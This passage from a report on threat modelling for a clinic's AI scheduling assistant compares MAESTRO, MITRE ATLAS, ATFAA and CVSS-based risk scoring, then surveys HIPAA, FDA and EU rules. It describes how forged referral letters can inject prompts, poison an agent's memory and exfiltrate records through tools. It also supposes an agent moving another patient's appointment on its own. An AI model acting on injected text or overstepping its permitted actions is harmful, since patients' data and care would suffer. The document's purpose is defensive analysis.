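The February 2025 lists fit the clinic badly in places. None of their 50 threats across the seven layers is called prompt injection, which Huang mentions only in a later section on conversational agents. The nearest entries are goal manipulation and attacks on input validation. All seven threats in layer 6 concern AI agents used as security tools, which the clinic doesn't have. Several in layer 7, such as false reviews and manipulated prices, concern marketplaces for agents. A small team would spend much of its meeting crossing out threats that don't apply.

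*MAESTRO*, a playbook that draws on an OWASP guide to multi-agent systems, recommends using the layers alongside OWASP's threat list. It treats the method as overkill for a simple LLM call with no tools, memory or autonomy. The clinic's assistant has all three, so the method applies, though almost anything called an agent would also pass this test.

The method is also changing. On 22 June 2026 the Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review, with ten layers in place of seven. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), a companion paper published the same day, groups them into three domains:

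- **Layers 1 to 3:** infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge.
- **Layers 4 to 7:** agency, environment and execution.
- **Layers 8 to 10:** governance and accountability.

Version 2 gives governance, safety, monitoring and identity management their own cross-cutting layers. The 2025 lists put attacks on an agent's identity in layer 7, beside the marketplace threats, so the change should help the clinic, whose worst threats came from one account with too much access. A team that writes "layer 4" in a threat model should add the version, or a later reader may look up the wrong layer.

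### MAESTRO applied to a network monitor

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied the seven-layer version to a prototype they had built at Texas Tech University. Their agent watches a computer network, uses an LLM to interpret unusual traffic, and adjusts some of its own settings. They identified ten threats and assigned each to a primary layer. They scored each threat by rating its likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3 and multiplying the three ratings. Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, scored the maximum of 27. Three threats scored 18, four scored 12 and two scored 9.

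They then tried two of the attacks. In the first, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, which increased the time between updates to the agent's dashboard from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. Elsewhere the paper gives the increase as about 13 times, but the detailed account of the test supports the smaller figure. In the second, they added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the file in which the agent keeps its history. The agent then treated the network as being under serious threat and recorded traffic for much longer after each anomaly, producing files so large that they slowed it down.

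In the second test, a false entry in a data store ended up exhausting the processor and memory, which is the kind of chain the cross-layer step should reveal. The result also casts doubt on the scores. Zambare and colleagues had rated this threat, knowledge base poisoning, as hard to exploit, which put it in joint last place with a score of 9. After the test, they described the attack as low-effort. With the highest rating for exploitability, it would have scored 27 and tied for first. However, they edited the history file by hand, and an outside attacker would first have to reach it.

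Two tables in the paper also assign different primary layers to four of the ten threats. Memory manipulation, for example, is under foundation models in one table and agent frameworks in the other. Huang's layer descriptions don't mention an agent's memory, so other teams are likely to disagree about where it belongs. This could matter at the clinic, which is responsible for threats filed under data or orchestration but may see those filed under the foundation model as the supplier's problem.

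Zambare and colleagues conclude that their results confirm MAESTRO's value, and argue that STRIDE is inadequate because it treats a system as static. They did not apply STRIDE to the same agent, so that argument is untested. Both of their attacks fit STRIDE's categories, since flooding the agent with traffic is denial of service and adding false entries to the history file is tampering with a data store. The study shows that a team can use MAESTRO to identify testable threats in a working system, but not whether another method would have missed them.

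### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The July data release, *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Each tactic has a set of techniques, which are particular ways of achieving that aim. The catalogue also contains protections and case studies. Many entries link to their counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which hospital security staff may already use.

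In autumn 2025 MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking AI agents to ATLAS, developed with Zenity, which sells security for such agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration files and finding out which tools it has. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with industry has contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and has moved ATLAS to monthly releases. The hospital company HCA Healthcare was among the contributors.

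One of the 14, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", describes the clinic's threat 1 almost exactly. The attacker gets the agent to put sensitive data into the input of a legitimate tool, which sends it outside the organisation. MITRE recommends limiting an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered its context, for instance by asking a person to confirm each action. At the clinic, the assistant would need approval to book anything once it had opened a referral letter. MITRE also advises that an agent acting on a user's behalf should have no permissions that the user lacks. That rule would prevent threat 2, in which a patient asks for a neighbour's results.

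ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which the OWASP lists don't do systematically. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic exercise, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. These grades are helpful because most of the evidence in this field comes from laboratories, but they don't estimate likelihood. A single attack on a software company is enough to make a technique "realized", so a clinic can learn little from that grade about how often anyone will try the technique there.

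Security teams can also use ATLAS to compare incidents. MITRE (2026) mapped the attack patterns around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. Blocking one can stop several attacks, much as the clinic's limit on EHR access addressed several threats that shared a precondition.

The catalogue covers adversaries, so it doesn't help with failures that involve no attacker, such as an assistant moving another patient's appointment because the diary is full. It also doesn't tell a team how to diagram its system or where to put trust boundaries. It works best once the team has a list of threats, as a source of known attack steps and tests.

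### ATFAA, an academic proposal

Researchers have also proposed frameworks, including the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), by Narajala and Narayan of Amazon Web Services. Their 2025 paper, also called *Securing Agentic AI*, describes nine threats and a companion set of six defensive strategies named SHIELD.

The most useful idea for the clinic is what they call a belief loop, in which an agent retrieves a false memory, acts on it and stores the result as further support. Suppose the assistant has saved a false address for a referring practice. It uses the address in a draft, then saves a summary of that conversation, so the memory contains the address twice. If an employee deletes the original note a few months later, many copies will remain. The clinic can prevent this by not letting the assistant save anything it learned from its own memory, or by recording each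 entry's origin so that staff can delete all the copies together.

Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that their defences have drawbacks. Monitoring for odd behaviour uses computing power and needs tuning to avoid false alarms. Tamper-proof logs are complex and may be expensive. Frequent identity checks annoy users, and strict separation is hard to maintain when an agent needs flexible access. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates ATFAA and SHIELD as strongest on infrastructure and trust boundaries, and weakest on behaviour inside the model, web security in the user's browser, interface design and effects that emerge when several agent frameworks work together. The clinic would need other guidance to deal with a browser flaw like the one EchoLeak used.

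### One clinic threat in three frameworks

In threat 7 on the clinic's list, a referral letter plants a false address for test results in the assistant's memory. The table applies plain STRIDE, OWASP's guide and the 2025 version of MAESTRO to this threat.

| Framework | How it classifies the threat | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering with the memory, then information disclosure in the reply | A link to one element of the diagram, and the question of who can write to it |
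| OWASP | T1 memory poisoning, and T15 manipulation of users when the clerk trusts the address | Known scenarios and ready-made protections, such as recording sources and keeping snapshots for rollback |
| MAESTRO | Tampering in layer 2 that passes through the orchestration code in layer 3 and reaches an outside practice in layer 7 | The path between the letter and the harm, and a prompt to ask whether the logs in layer 5 would show it |

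OWASP's T15 is the least obvious of these labels and perhaps the most helpful. In its example, a hijacked office assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, who trusts the assistant, sends the money. The clinic's clerk is in the same position when a draft contains a wrong address. To prevent this, the clinic could show the clerk where the address came from, or take addresses only from a directory that staff maintain.

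MAESTRO also adds something, but less, because a team that follows the letter's text through an ordinary data flow diagram, from the portal to the memory and out through the reply, would find the same path. STRIDE gives the shortest answer, but it still leads to the most important question, which is why a letter from outside can write to the memory at all.

### Do agents need a replacement for STRIDE?

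Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats unique to AI, such as data poisoning, and is poorly suited to agents that act autonomously or interact with one another. Zambare and colleagues go further and call it inadequate. The opposing view is that STRIDE's six categories still fit, and that a team only has to change the diagram to show the memory, the tool descriptions and every source of text.

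Much of the evidence for the opposing view is in the new frameworks. Four of OWASP's 17 threats are close to STRIDE categories under new names: privilege compromise, resource overload, repudiation and identity spoofing. Data poisoning, one of Huang's examples of a gap, fits STRIDE's tampering category, and model theft fits information disclosure. Huang also concedes that the core categories are still relevant and a good starting point, and suggests either adding AI-specific categories or adapting the old ones. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mostly about how much STRIDE needs to be adapted.

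Fitting a category is a weak test, though, because an attack nearly always fits one of STRIDE's six broad categories once somebody has described it. A checklist has to help people think of attacks they haven't heard of, and "could someone tamper with this?" may not bring a helpful-looking letter to mind. Drawing the memory as a data store helps, because the team then has to ask who can alter it. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection in their health assistant with STRIDE, but they already knew about it. A team of clinic managers and EHR specialists might not, and a named list with scenarios is more useful to them than an argument about which category an attack fits.

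Even with a better diagram, the team still has to ask what each text could make the agent do. This is a modest change that doesn't require adopting seven or ten layers.

The case against STRIDE is strongest when there is no attacker, as when the assistant makes a harmful booking change that the clinic has permitted. OWASP's T7 entry covers harmful actions that an agent takes without malicious input, though two of OWASP's three example models illustrate it with an attacker. The clinic's own question, what damage each tool could do when the agent uses it as permitted, is plainer and easier to apply.

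Replacing STRIDE would gain little for an assistant like the clinic's. The team can keep its diagram and its 66 questions, add the questions about text and permitted actions, and check the result against the 14 OWASP threats that apply. At two minutes per threat, that check takes about half an hour, and here it turned up the overwhelmed clerk and the compromised supplier. MAESTRO becomes more attractive if the clinic later connects the assistant to a hospital's scheduling agent and an insurer's billing agent. The team would then have to divide up the models, servers and logs of several organisations, none of which could draw a diagram of the whole system alone.

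## How is a list of threats turned into priorities?

The clinic's list has grown to 17 threats with the overwhelmed clerk and the compromised supplier from OWASP's guide, and the team can't work on all of them at once. Teams traditionally order such a list by multiplying each threat's likelihood by its impact. Nagaraja and Bahsi did this in one 2026 paper on the health assistant they had earlier modelled with STRIDE. In another, they scored whole attack paths with a formula borrowed from software security. Microsoft rejects the multiplication and ranks threats by impact. These approaches can put the same threats in opposite orders, and Nagaraja and Bahsi didn't check the ranking in either paper against real incidents.

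### Likelihood times impact

Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* starts from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking EHR data, and cutting off access to the system. Each goal is the root of an attack tree. OR nodes mark alternatives, such as stealing a user's login or infecting the user's computer. AND nodes mark conditions that must all hold. For example, to poison the model, the attacker needs access to the training data, a scheduled round of retraining, and weak checks on the data.

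From each tree they derive specific harms, and give each harm a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: needs an insider or unusual conditions | Negligible: no clinical harm |
| 2 | Unlikely: needs effort, stealth or a partial misconfiguration | Minor: affects a few non-critical patients, easy to reverse |
| 3 | Possible: feasible with moderate effort | Moderate: recoverable harm to one patient |
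| 4 | Likely: known techniques exist | Major: serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many |
| 5 | Almost certain: trivial, or already seen in the field | Catastrophic: life-threatening harm or system-wide failure |

A threat's likelihood score depends on how much technical skill and knowledge of clinical procedures the attacker needs. Several paths often lead to the same harm, and the score comes from the most feasible one. For example, an attacker could cause a misdiagnosis through prompt injection, which scores 4, or by tampering with the model, which scores 2 or 3, so the misdiagnosis gets a likelihood score of 4. An average would be misleading because it would fall whenever someone identified another difficult path, even though the easiest path was still available.

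Nagaraja and Bahsi printed scores only for the first goal, interference with medical procedures.

| Harm | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The order is plausible, but it depends on small judgements. An unauthorised procedure requires both prompt injection (rated 4) and manipulation of the orchestrator (rated 2 or 3). Nagaraja and Bahsi chose 3 as a balance. If they had chosen 2, the score would have been 8 and this harm would have come last. They rated the mixing of patients' data as moderate because staff can often reverse the effects. A mix-up that hides an allergy could be much worse. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to ask clinicians and security specialists to check the scores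 in later work.

Likelihood in this scheme means feasibility, so a 4 for prompt injection is not an estimate of how many hostile letters the clinic will receive in a year. Multiplying the scores also treats the labels as quantities, so a rare catastrophe (1 × 5 = 5) ranks below a possible minor nuisance (3 × 2 = 6).

### Scoring a whole attack path

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the likelihood judgement with part of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. CVSS is a standard that scores software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easy they are to exploit and their impact. Security teams mostly use it to decide which flaws in existing products to fix first. To apply it to a design, Nagaraja and Bahsi draw attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with each protective measure attached to the steps it makes harder.

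Most paths join a precondition, such as control of a user's account, to an execution step, such as sending a malicious prompt. Each step gets an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors describe what the attacker needs. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, sets a weight for each value a factor can take in its *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. A higher weight means an easier attack.

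| Factor | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; physically present 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Does the attack need special conditions? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; ordinary user 0.62; administrator 0.27 |
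| UI, user interaction | Must a legitimate user do something? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout that attacks stay within one system's area of control, and the privilege weights apply to that case. A step that anyone on the internet can easily carry out, without an account or a user's help, gets the highest possible score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

A system that doesn't exist yet has no known flaws to score. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore pick a similar flaw from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and reuse its settings. They combine the steps by four rules:

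- **Alternatives:** the group takes the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest option.
- **Joint or successive steps:** the path takes the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attacker.
- **Complexity:** the execution step takes its attack complexity from the majority of its preconditions, on the reasoning that a fragile foothold makes the next step harder too. A tie counts as high complexity.
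- **Impact:** the team adds it once, at the goal. Adding it at every step would count the same harm several times.

The impact depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

A high loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0. Nagaraja and Bahsi give each goal a single high loss, such as loss of integrity for interference with medical procedures, so the impact is always 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The base score is the path's exploitability plus the impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

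### The prompt-injection path, worked through

To interfere with medical procedures through prompt injection, an attacker first has to control what reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do this, any of which is enough. The table shows the exploitability of each one before and after a protection is added.

| Precondition | Before | Protection | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short sessions | 0.71 |
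| Hijacked user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to an approved device | 1.62 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 | Tighter user permissions | 1.23 |
| Stolen access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercepted web session | 2.22 | Stronger encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

Without protections, the easiest precondition scores 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have low attack complexity, so the injection step does too and also scores 3.89. The whole path therefore scores 3.89. Adding the impact score of 3.60 gives a base score of 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale.

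If the hospital hardens all five preconditions, the easiest two now score 1.62. Three of the five have high complexity, so the injection step is also rated high, and its score falls to 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22. The path's score is the lower figure, 1.62, and the base score drops to 5.3.

The hospital could instead leave the preconditions unchanged and add guardrails, such as normalising unusual characters and marking off untrusted text. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that guardrails raise the injection step's complexity to high. The preconditions still score 3.89, but the injection step scores 2.22, so the path also scores 2.22 and the base score is 5.9.

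| Protections | Easiest precondition | Injection step | Path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All five preconditions and human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

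Protecting only the users' computers helps little, because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Human approval doesn't lower the path score further once the hospital has hardened every precondition. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage of the method, because a team can use it to see when a planned control would only duplicate a reduction it already has. They still recommend approval as a last safeguard for high-impact clinical actions.

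They also worked through a path in which the attacker manipulates the orchestration code, for instance by adding a task. Controls on execution alone, including a fixed list of permitted tasks and checks on their order, lowered that path's score from 3.89 to 1.62. Hardening all the preconditions lowered it by the same amount. The clinic's planned limits on the booking tool are also controls on execution.

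### What the cost levels can show

The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and combine engineering effort, new infrastructure, day-to-day running and disruption to users. Level 1 is a small configuration change by one engineer that users don't notice. Level 2 adds something light, such as a software library, and perhaps a small extra step for some users. Level 3 needs several teams and some retraining. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme or a major change to people's work. Marking off untrusted text is level 1 and multi-factor login is level 3. Human approval is level 4 because the hospital has to keep staffing it.

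The cost levels make some choices easy. For example, guardrails cost no more than protecting users' computers and achieve a lower score. But a team can't use the levels to work out which package gives the largest reduction for its cost, which was one of the paper's research questions. The levels can't be added up, because the scale doesn't define how many level 2 projects equal one at level 3. The third row of the table lists the cost of hardening all the preconditions as 2–3, although this takes six separate controls. Costs also vary between sites. At the clinic, requiring approval for bookings that come from letters would cost less than level 4 suggests, because a clerk already handles each letter.

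### Why do most paths score 7.5?

Nagaraja and Bahsi report base scores for 15 branches of their trees across the three goals. Thirteen branches scored 7.5 and the other two scored 6.5 and 5.9, so a team could not use these scores to decide where to start.

Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to deliberate choices. They examined network attacks that mostly need no account, gave each goal one high loss, and assumed no protections were in place. In their view, how much a protection changes the score matters more than the starting score, and the trees show where each path is weak even when the totals match. They also concede that CVSS 3.1 cannot properly express some failures of LLM services, such as agents stuck in endless loops, and suggest moving to version 4.0.

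Exploitability is capped at 3.89 and impact is fixed at 3.60, so no path can score more than 7.5, and 13 of the 15 paths have that score. The impact score doesn't distinguish between them, because a fatal misdiagnosis and a temporary loss of access to records both count as 3.60. The simpler method of multiplying likelihood by impact did distinguish between degrees of harm.

Earlier evidence of this weakness comes from *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024), which rated 56 attacks on LLMs with CVSS and three other systems and concluded that none distinguished well between attacks. The CVSS attack vector, for example, was "network" for 55 of the 56. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that scoring whole paths gives CVSS more power to separate attacks, but their own starting scores don't support this. The 2024 study has weaknesses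 too. The researchers averaged and reviewed ratings from three LLMs, and averaging can hide differences. Even after averaging, the CVSS scores for the eight poisoning attacks ranged from 5.3 to 9.3, a useful spread.

Different assumptions would also widen the range of scores for the health assistant. *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, gives EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the same four exploitability settings as the unprotected prompt-injection path. Yet EchoLeak's base score is 9.3. The rating includes a small loss of integrity and treats the attack as spreading from one area of control to another. Without that spread, EchoLeak would score 8.2. The clinic's threat 1 arguably spreads in the same way, because a letter that subverts the assistant leads to a leak from the EHR.

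Nagaraja and Bahsi hold impact constant when they compare protections, so the score also doesn't reflect the clinic's most valuable change, the limit on EHR access. The path would still score 7.5 with only one record at risk. The team could correct for this by changing the loss of confidentiality from high to low, which counts as 0.22 and brings the base score to 5.3, although the loss might still be serious for the patient whose record leaked.

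The borrowed flaws are another source of uncertainty. Three of them support the score of 3.89 for a hijacked user's computer. The US National Vulnerability Database's (NVD) *CVE-2025-22457 Detail* describes one of the three, a bug in Ivanti's network gateway products, not in users' computers. It lists one rating with low attack complexity and one with high, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-22457* (2025) shows that the high-complexity rating is Ivanti's own. With high complexity, the precondition would score 2.22 and the whole path would start at 6.5 instead of 7.5. The other two flaws may still justify 3.89, since the method uses the worst candidate. But a hospital can't learn from any of the three how secure its own computers are.

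### The majority rule can reward the wrong change

Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate the complexity rule with two alternative preconditions, both of low complexity. When the hospital hardens one, the preconditions are split evenly between low and high. A tie counts as high, so the exploitability of the injection step falls from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other precondition as easily as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that a harder foothold typically leaves the attacker in a less permissive environment. That may be true for an attacker who takes the hardened route, but a sensible attacker will take the easy one, which is the assumption behind the rule for alternatives.

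They call the treatment of ties conservative. In risk assessment, a conservative assumption normally overstates the danger, whereas this one lowers the score.

Under this rule, a team can also lower its score by listing more attacks. The prompt-injection path initially has four low-complexity preconditions and one high-complexity one. If an analyst adds three more high-complexity preconditions, the split becomes four to four, and a tie counts as high. The base score then falls from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the hospital has changed nothing and every easy route is still open.

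A team can avoid both problems by scoring each route separately, from its precondition to the injection, and then taking the highest score. This correction leaves all the prompt-injection scores in the table unchanged, so the flaw matters less for the published example than for a team applying the method to its own trees.

### Does a hostile referral letter need any of the preconditions?

A stranger can send the clinic a forged referral letter without meeting any of the five preconditions: hijacking an account, hijacking a computer, stealing a key, intercepting a session or being a user of the system. The letter arrives by the usual route, and the assistant reads it because its task is to read referral letters.

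Nagaraja and Bahsi include indirect injection in their tree, for example through a poisoned knowledge base, but they place it after the preconditions, as if the attacker always had to compromise the prompt channel first. The flaw they chose to represent indirect injection doesn't seem to require that. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) describes an attack that uses a crafted email against software for connecting agents to Gmail, and does not mention needing a stolen account. The supplier disputes the entry and blames code that a user wrote without following the supplier's security practices.

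Before the clinic adds any protections, the missing route makes no difference, because the letter's path scores 3.89 and 7.5 anyway. It matters when the team chooses between protections. Hardening all five preconditions leaves the letter's base score at 7.5, even though this option looks better in the table than guardrails, with a base score of 5.3 against 5.9. Guardrails lower the letter's base score to 5.9, and adding a clerk's approval lowers it to 5.3. A clinic worried about letters should therefore start by controlling what the assistant does with the text, and add the extra login protection later.

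Even the reduction from guardrails is an assumption, because Nagaraja and Bahsi did not measure how much harder the guardrails make an attack. They changed the attack complexity from low to high, and CVSS has no setting in between. Guardrails may do nothing against the false notes about specialists' decisions that Sakib and colleagues tested. The clinic would learn more by testing its prototype with and without the guardrails.

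### Microsoft's impact-first rule

Microsoft objects to ranking threats by likelihood times impact, because multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss severe risks. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Microsoft instead recommends letting impact set the priority and likelihood shape the response. A team may rely on staff to escalate and review rare but severe failures, but it needs automatic controls for frequent ones.

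Microsoft makes this argument about systems on a massive scale, but a single clinic's assistant is far smaller. At 50,000 messages a year, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen at the clinic about once every 20 years. A supplier running the same assistant for 2,000 such clinics would see it about 100 times a year. The supplier therefore has good reason to fix the failure at once, while the clinic might reasonably deal with other threats first.

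Microsoft's example is also a weak argument against multiplying impact by likelihood, because the mistake is in using the likelihood per interaction. A team that multiplied impact by the expected number of cases per year would rank a failure that happens thousands of times a day near the top. The stronger reason to put impact first is that teams often can't estimate the number of cases. The clinic doesn't know how many forged letters it will receive, but it can work out what would happen if the assistant obeyed one.

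Impact alone doesn't determine which threats the team should fix first. In the clinic's original design, threats 1, 5, 6 and 9 could each affect many patients at once. If the team has time to fix only two of them this month, it also has to compare how easy the attacks are, how long each fix takes and how many other threats each fix would remove.

Developers often give priority to risks that threaten the product's success. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM and asked each to rank five risks relevant to their product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how severe a failure in live use would be, and 11 whether it could break regulations. The developers paid less attention to harms further from the product's success, including loss of privacy for end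 users. Some also gave a risk lower priority because the fix looked straightforward, but a serious threat with a quick fix is usually the best one to address first.

Other schemes score the agent as a whole instead of its individual threats. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which draws its examples from finance, rates impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). The clinic's assistant would get 1 for its replies and 5 for its bookings, so a single autonomy score would hide the main difference between its tools. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has twelve dimensions, including "aggregation risk", which covers harm through accumulation. CVSS has no equivalent factor for the clinic's threat 14, in which a son infers his mother's illness from her bookings.

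### Three clinic threats, ranked both ways

The next table applies the 1 to 5 scales to three threats in the clinic's original design. The scores are illustrative judgements.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Rank by product | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. The diary is full, so the assistant moves another patient's appointment | 5 | 3 | 15 | 1st | 3rd |
| 9. A forged letter makes the assistant cancel all of Monday's appointments | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2nd | 2nd |
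| 6. An intruder copies the assistant's access key and downloads all 20,000 records | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3rd | 1st |

Threat 10 gets a 5 for likelihood because the diary is often full and the booking tool permits the move, but the harm is usually recoverable and limited to one patient. Threat 9 takes moderate effort and could harm many patients. Threat 6 requires an intruder to get a program onto the server. The impact scale covers clinical harm but not privacy, so the team has to decide for itself that losing every record counts as a system-wide failure.

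The two methods produce opposite orders. When threats are ranked by the product, a small change in a likelihood rating can also change the order. If the team raises the likelihood of threat 6 from 2 to 3, it moves from last place to joint first. Ranking by impact avoids this problem, but it is still sensitive to doubts about the impact ratings. If the team rates the impact of the stolen records as 4 because nobody's treatment suffers, threat 6 ties with threat 9.

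CVSS ranks the threats differently again. The forged letter scores 7.5. The stolen key scores 5.5, because the intruder needs ordinary access to the server, which limits exploitability to 1.83. The moved appointment is the threat most likely to occur in the first week, but it gets no score because the formula measures an attacker's effort and this threat has no attacker.

The clinic can avoid much of the argument about these three threats by comparing their fixes. The planned limit on the booking tool helps with both threat 9 and threat 10, and the team can add it straight away, whatever the ranking. Replacing the assistant's key with temporary keys that each open a single record depends on the EHR supplier and may take months. The team should therefore request this the same day it adds the limit, and keep the assistant away from real records until the new keys are in place. Microsoft's advice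 on likelihood is useful here. Threat 10 would occur often enough to need an automatic limit. For threat 6, the clinic also needs an alert for unusual downloads and a named person who can cancel the key at night.

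## What do health law and patient-safety practice require before an agent goes live?

Before the clinic connects its assistant to real records, US law requires it to analyse the risks to patients' data, whether or not the assistant counts as a medical device. EU and UK data protection law has a similar effect, and England also requires a clinical safety assessment for health software. Device law requires more of manufacturers, but it usually doesn't cover an assistant that only books appointments and drafts routine replies. Most of these rules do little to address harm to patients when an agent does something it was allowed to do, but hospitals have older methods for that.

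### HIPAA's risk analysis

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on health data. Its Security Rule covers insurers, most care providers and their "business associates", companies that handle patient data for them. If the clinic's assistant passes messages to a rented model, the model's supplier is normally a business associate and must follow the rule too.

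The rule requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. The organisation must then reduce those risks to a reasonable level and reassess them when its systems change. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prescribes no method, but in its guidance it expects organisations to identify threats and vulnerabilities and judge likelihood and impact while they are still planning new technology.

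The clinic's data flow diagram and threat table, with a response for each threat, would cover most of this for the assistant. An analysis done before the clinic had an agent would not, because nobody then had reason to ask whether text in a referral letter could lead an agent to misuse its EHR account.

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. According to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*, organisations would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how patient data moves through their systems, make their risk analyses more specific, and run penetration tests every year. The map would be close to a data flow diagram. In the accompanying text, HHS said it expected a risk analysis to consider how much patient data an AI tool can access and who receives its output.

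None of this is in force. HHS has moved the projected date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The autumn 2026 agenda kept the July date (National Law Review, *Focus on Access to PHI*, 2026). The law firm Clark Hill suggests in *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* that HHS may be using the time to narrow the proposal. The existing rule already requires the analysis, so the clinic shouldn't wait for the final rule.

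A separate HIPAA rule became final in November 2026. It changes the Privacy Rule and leaves the Security Rule alone, although some people have described it as a security update (National Law Review, *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul*, 2026). It still affects the clinic's threat model. By July 2027, providers must send records to health apps that patients choose, and they may not use identity checks that impede access. If the clinic later lets the assistant handle records requests, the team will have to add those apps to the diagram and reassess spoofing.

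### Section 524B and the FDA's guidance

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Before such a device goes on sale, its maker must give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities, show that it has processes for keeping the device secure, and supply a list of software components. The section does not mention threat modelling.

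The FDA asks for threat modelling in its premarket cybersecurity guidance. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, mainly aligns the text with a new quality management rule. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) finds no new technical requirements in it and lists threat modelling among the unchanged expectations. The guidance is not legally enforceable, as 24x7's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance* notes of the previous version. But FDA reviewers use it to decide whether a submission is adequate, so a manufacturer that omits the threat model should expect questions.

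The guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends modelling the whole system around a device, including its suppliers, updates and disposal. Manufacturers should state their assumptions, and the FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network. For an agent, the matching assumption is that an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The FDA also wants a diagram of how an attack could harm many patients at once, and recommends judging security risks by how easy they are to exploit, because past incidents are a poor guide to how likely future ones are. Ranking the clinic's threats by impact follows similar reasoning.

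The MITRE and MDIC playbook teaches manufacturers how to do threat modelling. It sets no requirements and lets them choose their own method. It dates from 2021, so a team that applies it to an agent has to add its own questions about the text the agent reads and the tools it uses.

### Device law and the AI Act in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security, and to set minimum IT security measures for the settings where it will be used. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains how to assess security risks alongside safety risks. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, checks the manufacturer's work. Most other device software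 is in class I, and the manufacturer certifies it without outside review.
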